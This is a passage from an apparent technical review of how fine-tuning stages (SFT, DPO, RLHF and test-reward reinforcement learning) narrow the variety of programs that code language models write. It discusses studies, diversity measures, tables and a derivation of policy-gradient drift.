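The effect of meaningful cues is harder to dismiss, and it also matters for *DivAlgo*, whose standard prompt asks for a "correct, efficient" solution. Narula and colleagues tested Claude on a HumanEval problem about listing primes. It used a sieve in all five runs when the prompt stressed performance and trial division in all five when it stressed readability. The request for efficiency in *DivAlgo* may therefore have ruled out some approaches before sampling began. The human contestants also faced time limits, but many presumably stopped at the first solution that was fast enough.

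### Comparing models with and without tuning

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote less varied programs than people did and used a narrower range of algorithms. The models' programs were also more often correct and more efficient. For each of 100 of the easiest Codeforces problems in the CodeContests dataset, the study compared 20 correct human solutions in Python with at least 20 solutions generated by one of the models, using temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. It measured the overlap in code fingerprints and in the algorithms each program used. Wu and colleagues suspected that tuning on human preferences reduced the variety, but such a gap between models and people could also come from pretraining, another later stage of training, the sampler or the prompt.

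That last finding makes human variety a less clear target for models. If people's solutions vary partly because some are slow, a model that avoids the slow ones loses variety and improves. Wu and colleagues make this point and suggest that RLHF causes both changes. Their code experiment can't test whether RLHF is the cause, because it had no untuned version of either model. The open models they tried couldn't solve the problems.

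Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek Coder 6.7B before and after instruction tuning. They drew 100 programs per problem from each version at a temperature of 1 and calculated the effective number of algorithms among the correct ones. They drew only 20 per problem from GPT-4o because of the cost.

| Programs by | AtCoder, introductory | AtCoder, interview level | Codeforces, introductory | Codeforces, interview level |
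|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B, base | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, tuned | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| People | 2.08 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 2.20 |

Tuning reduced the variety of algorithms only on the easiest AtCoder problems. In the other three columns the tuned model used more algorithms than its base. Lee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to give one straightforward answer to simple problems but to explore several approaches to complex ones.

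The increases could simply result from the tuned model's higher success rate. On the interview-level AtCoder problems, the base model's pass@10 was 13%, and the tuned model's was 21%. The base model must often have had just a few correct programs, which lowers the effective number. For the earlier mixture of three algorithms, with shares of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the effective number averages 1.37 with three correct programs and about 1.6 with twenty. That difference is nearly as large as the reported rise from 1.35 to 1.58. The tuned model also solved problems that the base model couldn't, and those may allow more approaches.

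The introductory AtCoder problems are less affected by this, because both models solved most of them, with a pass@10 of 67% and 76%. The tuned model's programs were less varied on these problems, but only by 0.12, and the small language model that grouped the programs made obvious mistakes. These results give reason not to assume that tuning always narrows a model's output, though they are too uncertain to show that tuning widens it.

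GPT-4o's score of 1.22 on the same problems is harder to explain by sample size. For a model with the three shares above, drawing 20 correct programs instead of 100 would lower the score by about 0.05, but GPT-4o scored 0.32 below the tuned DeepSeek model. GPT-4o has no public base version for comparison, so its low score could come from its tuning or its pretraining data. It was also the most accurate model in the study, so the low score could instead come from being better at finding the best solution.

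The best-controlled comparison uses models that the researchers trained themselves. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B with rewards for passing tests, and sampled 200 programs per problem before and after this training. They measured similarity with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and layout. Across 2,745 model-problem pairs, the programs became more alike in 57% and less alike in 36%. The average loss of diversity was small, at 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

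Those figures include programs that failed. The training also raised pass@1 by an average of 9.5 points, so some of the variety may have been lost because the models wrote fewer incorrect programs. Le Bronnec and colleagues report how similar the correct programs were after training, but not before. Variety usually rose when they changed how the same test results earned reward. Programs became less alike in 67% of comparisons when a program earned reward only if its whole group of samples would have failed without it, and in 77% when there was an explicit bonus for dissimilar programs.

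Models trained with the same reward still repeated themselves to very different degrees. After training on tests alone, two correct programs for the same basic Python problem had an average similarity of 0.73 for both Qwen models and 0.50 for Olmo. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this gap. When Le Bronnec and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen3-4B five times, its diversity score over all programs had a standard deviation of only 0.024. The similarity of the final programs is therefore not enough to show that one model was trained on a narrower reward than another.

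## Which stage of training narrows the output?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which stage narrows the output. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier work traced the loss of variety to DPO in stories and to SFT in reasoning, while *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* pointed to the reward step in creative tasks. Those studies used different models and training data, so the stage was not the only difference between them. Karouzos and colleagues instead compared 13 checkpoints from one family, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and its descendants, on the same 15 tasks.

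Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. In SFT, Think learns from about 2.3 million worked solutions by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learns from about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Six more models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

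The table shows how much variety changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. Variety here means the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt.

| Tasks | Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15, average | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| All 15, average | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| All 15, average | RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |
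| HumanEval | Think | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28% |
| HumanEval | Instruct | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23% |
| MBPP | Think | −72 | +1 | +1 | 31% |
| MBPP | Instruct | −62 | −13 | −2 | 24% |

SFT removes the most variety in every row that includes it, but these percentages understate the effect of the later stages, which have less left to remove. After SFT, the Instruct line keeps 62% of the base model's variety on average. DPO then removes 23 percentage points, or 37% of what remained, which is about the same proportion as SFT removed. The Think line keeps only 38% after SFT, and DPO removes about a tenth of that. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect on an already narrow model because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway.

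The Instruct line's SFT figure also combines two steps, because its developers started that stage from the Think model after SFT rather than the base model. Variety first fell to 38%, then rose to 62% when the model trained on the broader examples. SFT can evidently restore variety as well as remove it, although some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrow model.

This recovery hardly happened on code. On HumanEval, the distance between answers was 0.411 for the base model, 0.109 after the Think line's SFT and 0.112 after the Instruct line's. On MBPP, the three figures were 0.291, 0.081 and 0.111. The Instruct model may write similar programs largely because it started from a model that already did, so the two lines are not independent evidence about code.

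The 15-task average also exaggerates DPO's effect on code. In the Instruct line, DPO causes its largest losses on tasks other than writing programs, such as summarising news articles and predicting a program's output. On the two benchmarks that require writing a program, SFT causes most of the loss in both lines.

### Fewer wrong programs, or fewer kinds of correct program

Some of that loss is an improvement, because the tuned models write fewer wrong programs. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues report that less than 10% of the loss remains when only correct programs are compared.

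That figure is based on very few programs from the base model, which passes HumanEval's tests only 1.6% of the time. In 16 attempts at each of 164 problems, it wrote about 42 correct programs, which cover only 23 problems. The final Instruct model solved 161 problems at least once, so the comparison is between a few problems, probably easy ones, and nearly the whole benchmark. The base model's HumanEval score is also suspiciously low, since it passes 24% of the time on MBPP, which has similar short Python problems. It may have lost many points because of formatting.

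MBPP is a fairer test because the three models solve similar shares of its problems. Within 16 attempts, the base model solves 54%, the final Instruct model 53% and the final Think model 58%. Karouzos and colleagues write that 38% of the loss on MBPP is real narrowing among correct programs, but if their table is right, the share is more than 60%. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance falls by 0.202 across all programs and by 0.132 among correct ones, which is 65% as much. For the Instruct model, the share is 62%. That leaves 38% explained by the removal of wrong programs, so they may have swapped the two parts.

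The next table shows how varied the correct MBPP programs are at each stage of training, measured with an embedding model for English sentences, an embedding model for code, and syntax-tree distance. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Version | Samples that pass | Sentence embedding | Code embedding | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24% | 0.196 | 0.310 | 0.927 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 32% | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.683 |
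| Instruct, after DPO | 33% | 0.059 | 0.118 | 0.777 |
| Instruct, after RL | 38% | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.693 |
| Think, after SFT | 41% | 0.058 | 0.124 | 0.533 |
| Think, after DPO | 41% | 0.067 | 0.162 | 0.611 |
| Think, after RL | 44% | 0.064 | 0.130 | 0.590 |

All three measures drop sharply at SFT in both lines, but their changes during DPO are less consistent. In the Instruct line, both embedding distances fall by more than a third during DPO, while the syntax trees become more varied. In the Think line, all three measures rise slightly. On HumanEval, syntax-tree variety also rises during DPO in both lines, and reinforcement learning then reduces it on both benchmarks. DPO may teach a model to add optional parts, such as type hints or input checks, which change the tree but not the algorithm. Nobody has tested this, so it would be premature to say that DPO makes the algorithms more varied.

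The paper's summary of the syntax trees overstates the contrast by comparing the Think model's 0.53 on HumanEval with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP, a different benchmark. On HumanEval, the base model scores 0.59, though this again comes from very few programs.

### How much of the loss comes from the sampler

Karouzos and colleagues drew every sample at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so their figures combine the effects of training and sampling. As a check, they also sampled the base model at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. Averaged over all tasks, its output was about 11% less varied at the study's settings. They conclude that temperature can't explain a loss of 62%.

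On MBPP, however, the base model's distance was 0.431 at the recommended settings and 0.291 at the study's, so changing the sampler settings alone reduced it by about a third. The check also left out the tuned models. A low temperature can narrow a tuned model's output more than its base model's, which would make the same training appear to do more damage.

The second-largest-number example shows how large this effect can be. Variety here is the chance that two draws use different approaches. At a temperature of 1, that chance is 0.73 for the base model and 0.40 for the model tuned with typicality bias, so tuning keeps 55% of the variety. At a temperature of 0.6, the chances are 0.63 and 0.17, so tuning appears to keep only a little over a quarter, although neither model has changed.

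The stage percentages therefore describe the loss at one low temperature, and the loss in the learned distribution could be a good deal smaller.

### Repeated attempts, voting and reasoning

The loss of variety matters most to people who draw many samples. On MBPP, going from one attempt to 16 raises the base model's score by 30 points, the Instruct model's by 15 and the Think model's by 14. The Instruct model does much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model catches up with it at 16 attempts.

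Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, also works better when the answers vary. On school-level maths problems, voting adds 24 points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to the Think model's. Much of that difference is because the Think model is already right 93% of the time and has little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because the Think model with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on maths are both right about 49% of the time. Voting adds 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers are about twice as varied.

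To find out whether the written reasoning causes the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip straight to the answer. The programs did not become more varied. The distance fell from 0.089 to 0.083 on MBPP and from 0.117 to 0.060 on HumanEval, where the pass rate also dropped from 88% to 56%. The narrowing on code therefore doesn't depend on the written reasoning. The paper's broader claim that no task regained variety is too strong, because the distance for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, though those summaries were much worse.

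### Models that skipped SFT and DPO

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but their training also changed little else. On MBPP, all six pass 24% to 25% of the time, compared with 24% for the base model. These results are therefore weak evidence about how much reinforcement learning would narrow a model's output if it did improve performance.

Only one RL-Zero model, a version trained for longer on code rewards, became good at HumanEval, passing 67% of the time. The distance between its correct programs is 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. This difference suggests narrowing, but the base figure comes from the same handful of problems as before.

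Karouzos and colleagues also compare rewards. The model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. They conclude that narrower rewards remove more variety and that the code reward removes the most. The evidence for this is thin. The format model's average depends heavily on one task, predicting program output, where its answers were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, it kept about 93%. The model trained on general rewards kept about 87%, slightly less than the code model, although it kept more on the three code tasks. On the eight tasks outside code and reasoning, the code model trained for longer kept 94%, while the one trained for less time kept 85%. With so few training runs, these differences could be due to chance.

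### When the task has no single right answer

Shypula and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that preference-tuned models produce more varied programs. Their 108 tasks leave open what the program should compute, so their score depends on how often the programs behave differently. They drew 32 programs per task from models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and called a program valid if it returned a value for every test input without an error.

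Every kind of tuning raised this score well above the base model's. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) scored 2.49 standard deviations above SFT models, where 0.8 counts as a large difference. DPO models scored only 0.39 above SFT models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when Shypula and colleagues kept only the valid programs, the RL models scored 3.12 standard deviations below the SFT models.

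Both results can be true because one counts the different behaviours among all the programs sampled, while the other measures the share of valid programs that behave differently from each other. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, with 9 different behaviours, and a reinforcement-trained model writes 28 valid programs out of 32, with 18 different behaviours. The second model repeats itself more, with 64% as many behaviours as valid programs compared with 90% for the first, but it writes so many more valid programs that it still produces twice as many different behaviours.

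The real scores may exaggerate this benefit, since the main formula also counts a working program and a broken one as different. The result for valid programs alone is closer to what happens on a fixed problem, and it suggests narrowing. In that comparison, SFT and reinforcement-trained models no longer differed clearly in how much their programs varied in wording or syntax trees, but the reinforcement-trained models' programs did the same thing more often.

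The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is also smaller than the number of samples suggests. It appears to use nine pairs, from three Tülu 3 models with three prompts each. All three models had already been through DPO before reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The result is therefore better evidence about the whole sequence of training than about human preferences.

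### Evidence from human ratings

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of human preferences much better, though on text rather than code. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the fine-tuned model against it, with a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 from the model after it. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature did not itself reduce the variety.

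The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which checks whether sentences imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Because the RLHF run started from the SFT model, the drop in variety is good evidence that training on human ratings can narrow a model beyond what SFT has done. The diversity comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show which stage removed more variety.

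In the same experiment, increasing beta reduced variety for a given post. The formula derived earlier for the optimum of preference training predicts the opposite, since a larger beta should keep a model closer to its reference and so preserve variety. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, but it suggests that a real training run can end far enough from the optimum that the formula predicts the wrong direction for beta's effect.

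"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF in a second set of models, trained to follow instructions. The paper suggests that its diversity measures may be the reason, because they suit short texts better than long answers. The training data may also explain the result. The summarisation model learned from summaries that many people wrote, while the SFT examples for the instruction models all came from one model, text-davinci-003. If those examples had already made the instruction models' output narrow, RLHF would have had little diversity left to remove, as was the case for DPO in the Think line.

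SFT alone can narrow a model's output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, varied the amount of SFT data and the training settings, then measured how much a model's stories differed in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. The more closely a model fitted the SFT examples, the less varied its stories were. Adding more examples of the same kind reduced the variety further, because the model learned their narrow distribution more accurately.

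### How much is due to preference training

The best estimate for code comes from the correct MBPP programs. By both embedding measures, DPO accounts for none of the loss of variety in the Think line and about 30% in the Instruct line. SFT accounts for nearly all the rest. On this evidence, narrow example data are the main cause, but preference training can remove a large part of the variety that SFT leaves.

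Human raters may not have contributed directly to even that 30%. Most of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as preferable to a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged other pairs. Karouzos and colleagues describe no human ratings. The typicality bias of human raters therefore can't directly explain the narrowing during DPO, although the judging model may have learned a similar bias. The SFT examples could also reflect older preferences, because the models that wrote them had themselves been tuned.

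The estimate comes from one model family, and the two lines differ in their starting points, answer formats and preference pairs as well as in the breadth of their examples. To separate these causes, researchers would need to fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on programs from a few sources and the other on programs from many, then train both on the same human preference data. If preference training removed much more variety from the copy trained on many sources, that would confirm that narrow examples had been hiding its effect on code.

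## Do rewards from passing tests narrow it too?

Developers now train code models heavily on test rewards, and models trained purely on tests often narrow too. Raters may favour the sort because it looks familiar, but a test suite gives every passing program a reward of 1. If human taste were the only cause of the sameness, models trained this way would keep writing all five solutions to the second-largest-number task.

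### What equal rewards leave open

With a KL penalty, the best distribution keeps equally rewarded programs in the same proportions as the reference model, so beta only determines how often the model passes. Dymetman (2026) derives the relation between beta and the pass rate in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. To reach a 90% pass rate, beta must be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. As beta approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with every failing program removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. In the example, the filtered model has exactly the shares in the original table.

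Many developers drop the penalty, as the Mellum2 team did, which leaves the pass rate as the whole objective. A model that passes every time scores 1 whether it writes only sorts, only recursions or any mixture of the five, so the mixture a trained model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

### How the more common program pulls ahead

Give every program y its own score z(y), so that its share of the model's output is exp(z(y)) divided by the sum of that quantity over all programs. Let r(y) be its reward and R the mean reward. Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes each score in proportion to its effect on R:

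dR/dz(y) = share(y) × (r(y) − R)

The share appears because the model learns only from programs it writes, and it writes common ones more often. For a passing program, r(y) is 1, so the score rises at a rate of share(y) × (1 − R). The log-odds of two programs is the difference between their scores. If programs a and b both pass, then per unit of learning rate

rate of change of the log-odds = (share of a − share of b) × (1 − R)

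Suppose the base model passes half the time. The original table counted only correct programs, so the sort makes up 0.20 of everything the model writes and recursion 0.04. The log-odds of the sort over recursion rise at a rate of (0.20 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step multiplies the sort's 5-to-1 lead by about 1.008. The lead grows even though both programs get the same reward, because the model writes the sort five times as often. It stops growing only when the model passes every time, because 1 − R is then zero.

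We can calculate how far the lead grows before that if we assume the model can fail in so many ways that no single failing program has much probability. The ratio of the total probability of failing to a passing program's probability then falls by the same amount for every passing program. When the pass rate goes from 50% to 90%, the ratio falls by about 2.4 for both programs, from 2.5 to 0.13 for the sort and from 12.5 to 10.1 for recursion. The table shows how this changes the mixture of passing programs.

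| Pass rate | Sort | One pass | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The learning rate affects how long this takes but not the shares at a given pass rate. In this idealised setting, a model can't improve much on a problem without also narrowing.

A common program can gain on a rarer one even if it passes less often. If the sort passed only 80% of the time and recursion always passed, with the mean reward still 0.5, the log-odds of the sort over recursion would change at 0.20 × 0.3 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.04, so the sort would still gain, at least early in training.

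The derivation gives every program an independent score, which no real network does. A single program usually has a tiny share of the probability, so its own drift is negligible. For the drift to favour an algorithm such as sorting, rewarding one program that sorts has to make other programs that sort more likely too. That seems likely, since they share openings such as `return sorted(`, but the derivation leaves this effect out, so the table is only a rough guide to real models.

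### Which algorithms have the drift

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same drift for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doubles the rate in the example to 0.16. Rad, Filom and colleagues prove that if training continued forever, the passing program with the largest initial share would take over completely. Their experiments on Python tasks test a different prediction, about how errors in the tests affect accuracy, so they don't confirm this one.

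d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extend the result to two variants. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. On any one problem, both follow the same average path at different speeds, so the table above applies to them as well.

Natural policy gradient doesn't cause this drift. It in effect divides each program's update by its share, so the shares of equally rewarded programs grow by the same percentage and the odds between them stay the same. Rad and colleagues get the same result from a series of small steps, each with a KL penalty for departing from the current model. They call this GRPO with KL regularization, a name that could mislead because developers usually penalize distance from a fixed reference model instead. That usual penalty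 pulls the odds back toward the reference model's but doesn't remove the drift.

Sampling noise adds a random component. With 16 samples per group, a program with a share of 0.04 is missing from about half the groups. If two passing programs start out equally common, one will get ahead by luck, and the drift then enlarges its lead. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which chance alone can eliminate a variant that has no disadvantage. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size but never vanish, so natural policy gradient would have them too. A program that has become rare is also unlikely to recover, because its training signal fades to nothing as its share does, as d'Aliberti and colleagues prove.

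### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The filtered model is the ideal result of training with a small penalty, but Dymetman argues that a real network may be unable to represent it. Reproducing the right mixture of all passing programs requires choices at many tokens to depend on one another, while writing just one of those programs takes only a fixed choice at each token.

To illustrate this, Dymetman built a toy language of 27 sequences, each with three tokens drawn from a set of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model is handicapped because it must choose the last token based only on the middle one.

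With beta at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with beta at 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. The filtered model would have given almost half its probability to the six passing sequences that the trained model rarely produced.

The handicap explains the loss of those six sequences, but probably not the final collapse from three to one. The handicapped model could pick any first token and copy it twice. It would then pass every time, write three different sequences and stay closer to the reference, so it would score higher than with the single sequence. Training seems to have settled on a lower-scoring solution. Dymetman reports a similar collapse without the handicap, and found that starting from a solution at a larger beta greatly reduced it, so the path of training matters here as well.

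Dymetman proposes aiming at the filtered model directly, using the opposite direction of KL. One way to do this is to sample programs from the reference model, keep those that pass and train on them. Each kind of passing program then influences the model in proportion to how often the reference model writes it. In the toy example, however, the restricted model closest to the target by this measure passed only 39% of the time. A large network has far fewer restrictions and might do better, but on hard problems the reference model may produce very few passing programs to train on.

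### What happened in training runs

The most direct measurements come from ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues built from five kinds of short puzzle: colouring a graph, reaching a target number, solving an equation in steps, choosing ingredients for a snack and writing a small Python function. Each puzzle has several right answers, and the checker identifies which one the model gave. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same puzzle differ. For the original shares in the second-largest-number example, that chance would be 0.73.

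They trained three models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 384 puzzles of each kind and tested them on 128 others. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff, so the sampler can't account for the narrowing. The largest model's correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of puzzle. It could solve 73 of the 128 Python test puzzles in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. The chance that two correct answers differ, averaged over the puzzles where they could measure it, fell by about 99% for the smallest model and by 51% to 65% for the other two.

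The Python result comes from number puzzles that differ from ordinary coding. In each puzzle, the model gets four numbers and must write one expression that returns a divisor of each, other than 1 and the number itself. Two programs count as different if they return different divisors, whatever algorithms they use. The numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93 have 4, 2, 2 and 2 such divisors, which makes 32 right answers. In the basic version, no number exceeds 96, so an expression that tries 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn solves every puzzle. A model that settles on this general method loses variety by this measure.

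The number puzzle is a better comparison, because different expressions can reach the same target, much as different algorithms can return the same output. After training with Dr. GRPO, the smallest model's chance of giving two different correct expressions was 0.017. When d'Aliberti and colleagues added a remedy they call replay, it was 0.538. Both runs started from the same model and used the same checker to assign rewards.

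Replay stores one example of each kind of correct answer the model has found, up to 16 per puzzle, and keeps training on them with equal weight. The model therefore trains on a rare answer as much as a common one, even if it no longer writes the rare one. Across the five kinds of puzzle, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the largest model's chance of solving a puzzle within eight attempts by 28 percentage points. The chance that two correct answers differ rose 13 points. Much of the benefit comes from storing any correct answer at all, since storing only the first one for each puzzle gave the smallest model 58% of the gain in variety.

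For ordinary code, replay would need a checker that can distinguish between algorithms, which a test suite can't do. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried replay with a 7-billion-parameter code model on 21 Codeforces problems that accept several outputs. The share of samples that passed during training rose by 1.4 percentage points, but they report no measure of variety for these problems.

They also tested the KL penalty, again on the smallest model. With beta at 0.3, the model's answers to the ingredient puzzles stayed as varied as before training (0.93, compared with 0.91), and it solved 83% of the puzzles within eight attempts. This fits the prediction that equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. But a penalty strong enough to preserve variety can also prevent the model from learning. On the equation puzzles, the same penalty limited success within eight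 attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

Seven commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also gave very repetitive answers to these puzzles, with an effective number of correct answers between 1.17 and 1.47. No versions of these models trained without test rewards were available for comparison, so the narrowing could have come from any stage of training.

The evidence of narrowing is weaker for ordinary programs. In the test-reward runs by Le Bronnec and colleagues, the narrowing was much milder than on ModeBench. According to the drift formula, narrowing should be greatest on problems where the pass rate rises a lot and several approaches were already common. A broad coding benchmark also contains many other problems, which may be one reason the narrowing was milder.

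### Falling entropy is partly good news

Researchers often track entropy during reinforcement learning, because it is easy to compute and usually falls. If P is the pass rate, the entropy of a model's output over kinds of program is

entropy = entropy of passing or failing + P × entropy among passing programs + (1 − P) × entropy among failing programs

Suppose the failing programs are spread evenly over 100 kinds. At a pass rate of 50%, with the original shares, the total entropy is about 3.7. At a pass rate of 90%, it is 2.1 if the mixture of passing programs stays the same and 1.3 if the mixture narrows through the drift. So about two thirds of the fall comes from writing fewer failing programs, which is the purpose of the training. You can't distinguish this from a loss of algorithms by looking at an entropy curve alone. Researchers also usually compute entropy over tokens, where a choice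 between two variable names counts as much as an equally balanced choice between a sort and a heap.

A loss of entropy can also stop learning. If every sample in a group gets the same reward, GRPO and its variants have nothing to compare and make no update. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained their smallest model on the Python puzzles, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. By the end, each of the five runs gave the same text in all eight attempts at a puzzle, but they solved only 34% of the puzzles on average. Because the attempts were identical, the reward could no longer correct the wrong answers.

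The methods Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are meant to prevent this by restricting or penalising some token updates. They preserve uncertainty about tokens, which may or may not preserve a variety of algorithms.

### Losing problems instead of algorithms

A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k with k up to the hundreds. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

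They report the same crossover for code. One of their models had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. They tested it on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and also tested DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench. Code suits this comparison because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas a wrong mathematical argument can end in the right number. However, the starting models for code had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a tuned model. A true base model might compare differently.

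This finding can occur without any loss of variety among passing programs. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate on problem A from 30% to 90% and lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, even if the model used a single algorithm for each problem before and after training. Conversely, the model could go from five algorithms to one on problem A without lowering pass@256.

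The drift also can't explain the crossover by itself. In the same idealised model, the average update always raises the pass rate on the problem it trains on. If a model stops solving problem B, the cause must therefore be bad luck in sampling or training on other problems. Training on other problems could connect the two kinds of loss, because a model that learns to use a greedy algorithm on most problems may stop trying dynamic programming on the few that need it.

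Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. Their main comparison used the same temperature and top-p as Karouzos and colleagues did, and those settings may have put the trained models at a disadvantage there too. How much the crossover matters in practice also depends on how many samples people draw.

Later results suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a model trained with Dr. GRPO to its base model on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 32 answers per problem. The share of problems solved fell on four benchmarks and rose slightly on two. The largest fall was on the competition problems in AMC23, from 87.5% to 76.7%. A model trained with MaxRL solved 85% of the same problems. Yue and colleagues had found little difference among six algorithms, but MaxRL wasn't one of them. The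 85% comes from a single run, though, and MaxRL did badly on the equation puzzles. The share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37% during training, then fell to zero and never recovered.

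## What can the convergence tell us about the reward signal?

A test reward can leave a model writing almost nothing but programs that sort, even if it never scores them above programs that use a heap. Twenty sorting programs in a row therefore don't show that anything in training favoured sorting. At least six explanations predict the same twenty programs, and in the first three rows below, no reward scored a sorting program above another correct one.

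| Explanation | An observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The sampler hides the other approaches | They reappear at T = 1 without top-k or top-p |
| The SFT examples are nearly all sorts | The SFT checkpoint already writes little else, before any reward training |
| The reward is indifferent, and the reference model or the training dynamics break the tie | The same reward, applied to a model that starts out favouring recursion, produces recursion |
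| Sorting really is better | Sorts also win on something the reward didn't measure, such as hidden tests or the time a reviewer needs to find a planted bug |
| Training amplifies a slight or irrelevant preference | Raters who know that both programs pass choose the sort only slightly more often, or stop doing so once length and layout match |
| The reward model is wrong | It scores the sort higher on pairs where raters split evenly or choose the other program |

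The samples do little to narrow this list. At a temperature of 0.2, the twenty sorting programs are only about seven times as likely to come from the tuned models in the earlier examples as from the untuned base model, and they barely help distinguish the other five explanations from one another.

The most decisive test for an indifferent reward is to repeat the training with the same reward but a different starting point. Suppose the reference model writes recursion 40% of the time and the sort 8%, the reverse of the original example. If raters prefer the sort 60–40 and beta is 0.1, the sort still makes up 83% of programs at the optimum. If the reward only checks tests and there is no KL penalty, the drift described earlier raises recursion to about 99% of passing programs by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. Most released models can't be tested this way because the test requires the ability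 to repeat their training.

### Reading a reward gap back from the model

With access to both the reference model and the tuned one, we can do better than guess from samples. For two programs a and b, the formula for the optimum of preference training rearranges to

r(a) − r(b) = beta × (log(tuned(a) / tuned(b)) − log(ref(a) / ref(b)))

So the reward gap equals beta times the change in log-odds. In the example where raters chose the sort 60–40, the reference model gives the sort a probability of 0.40 and the one-pass solution 0.25, so the odds of the sort against the one-pass solution are 1.6, with a logarithm of 0.47. After training with a beta of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.975 and 0.0106, so the odds are about 92, with a logarithm of 4.52. The log-odds have risen by 4.05. Multiplying that by beta gives 0.405, the reward gap that a 60–40 vote implies.

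About 1,000 correct programs from each model at T = 1 would be enough for a good estimate. The tuned model's sample would contain only about 11 one-pass solutions, but multiplying by beta reduces the sampling error to about 0.03, which would put the raters' preference between roughly 59% and 61%.

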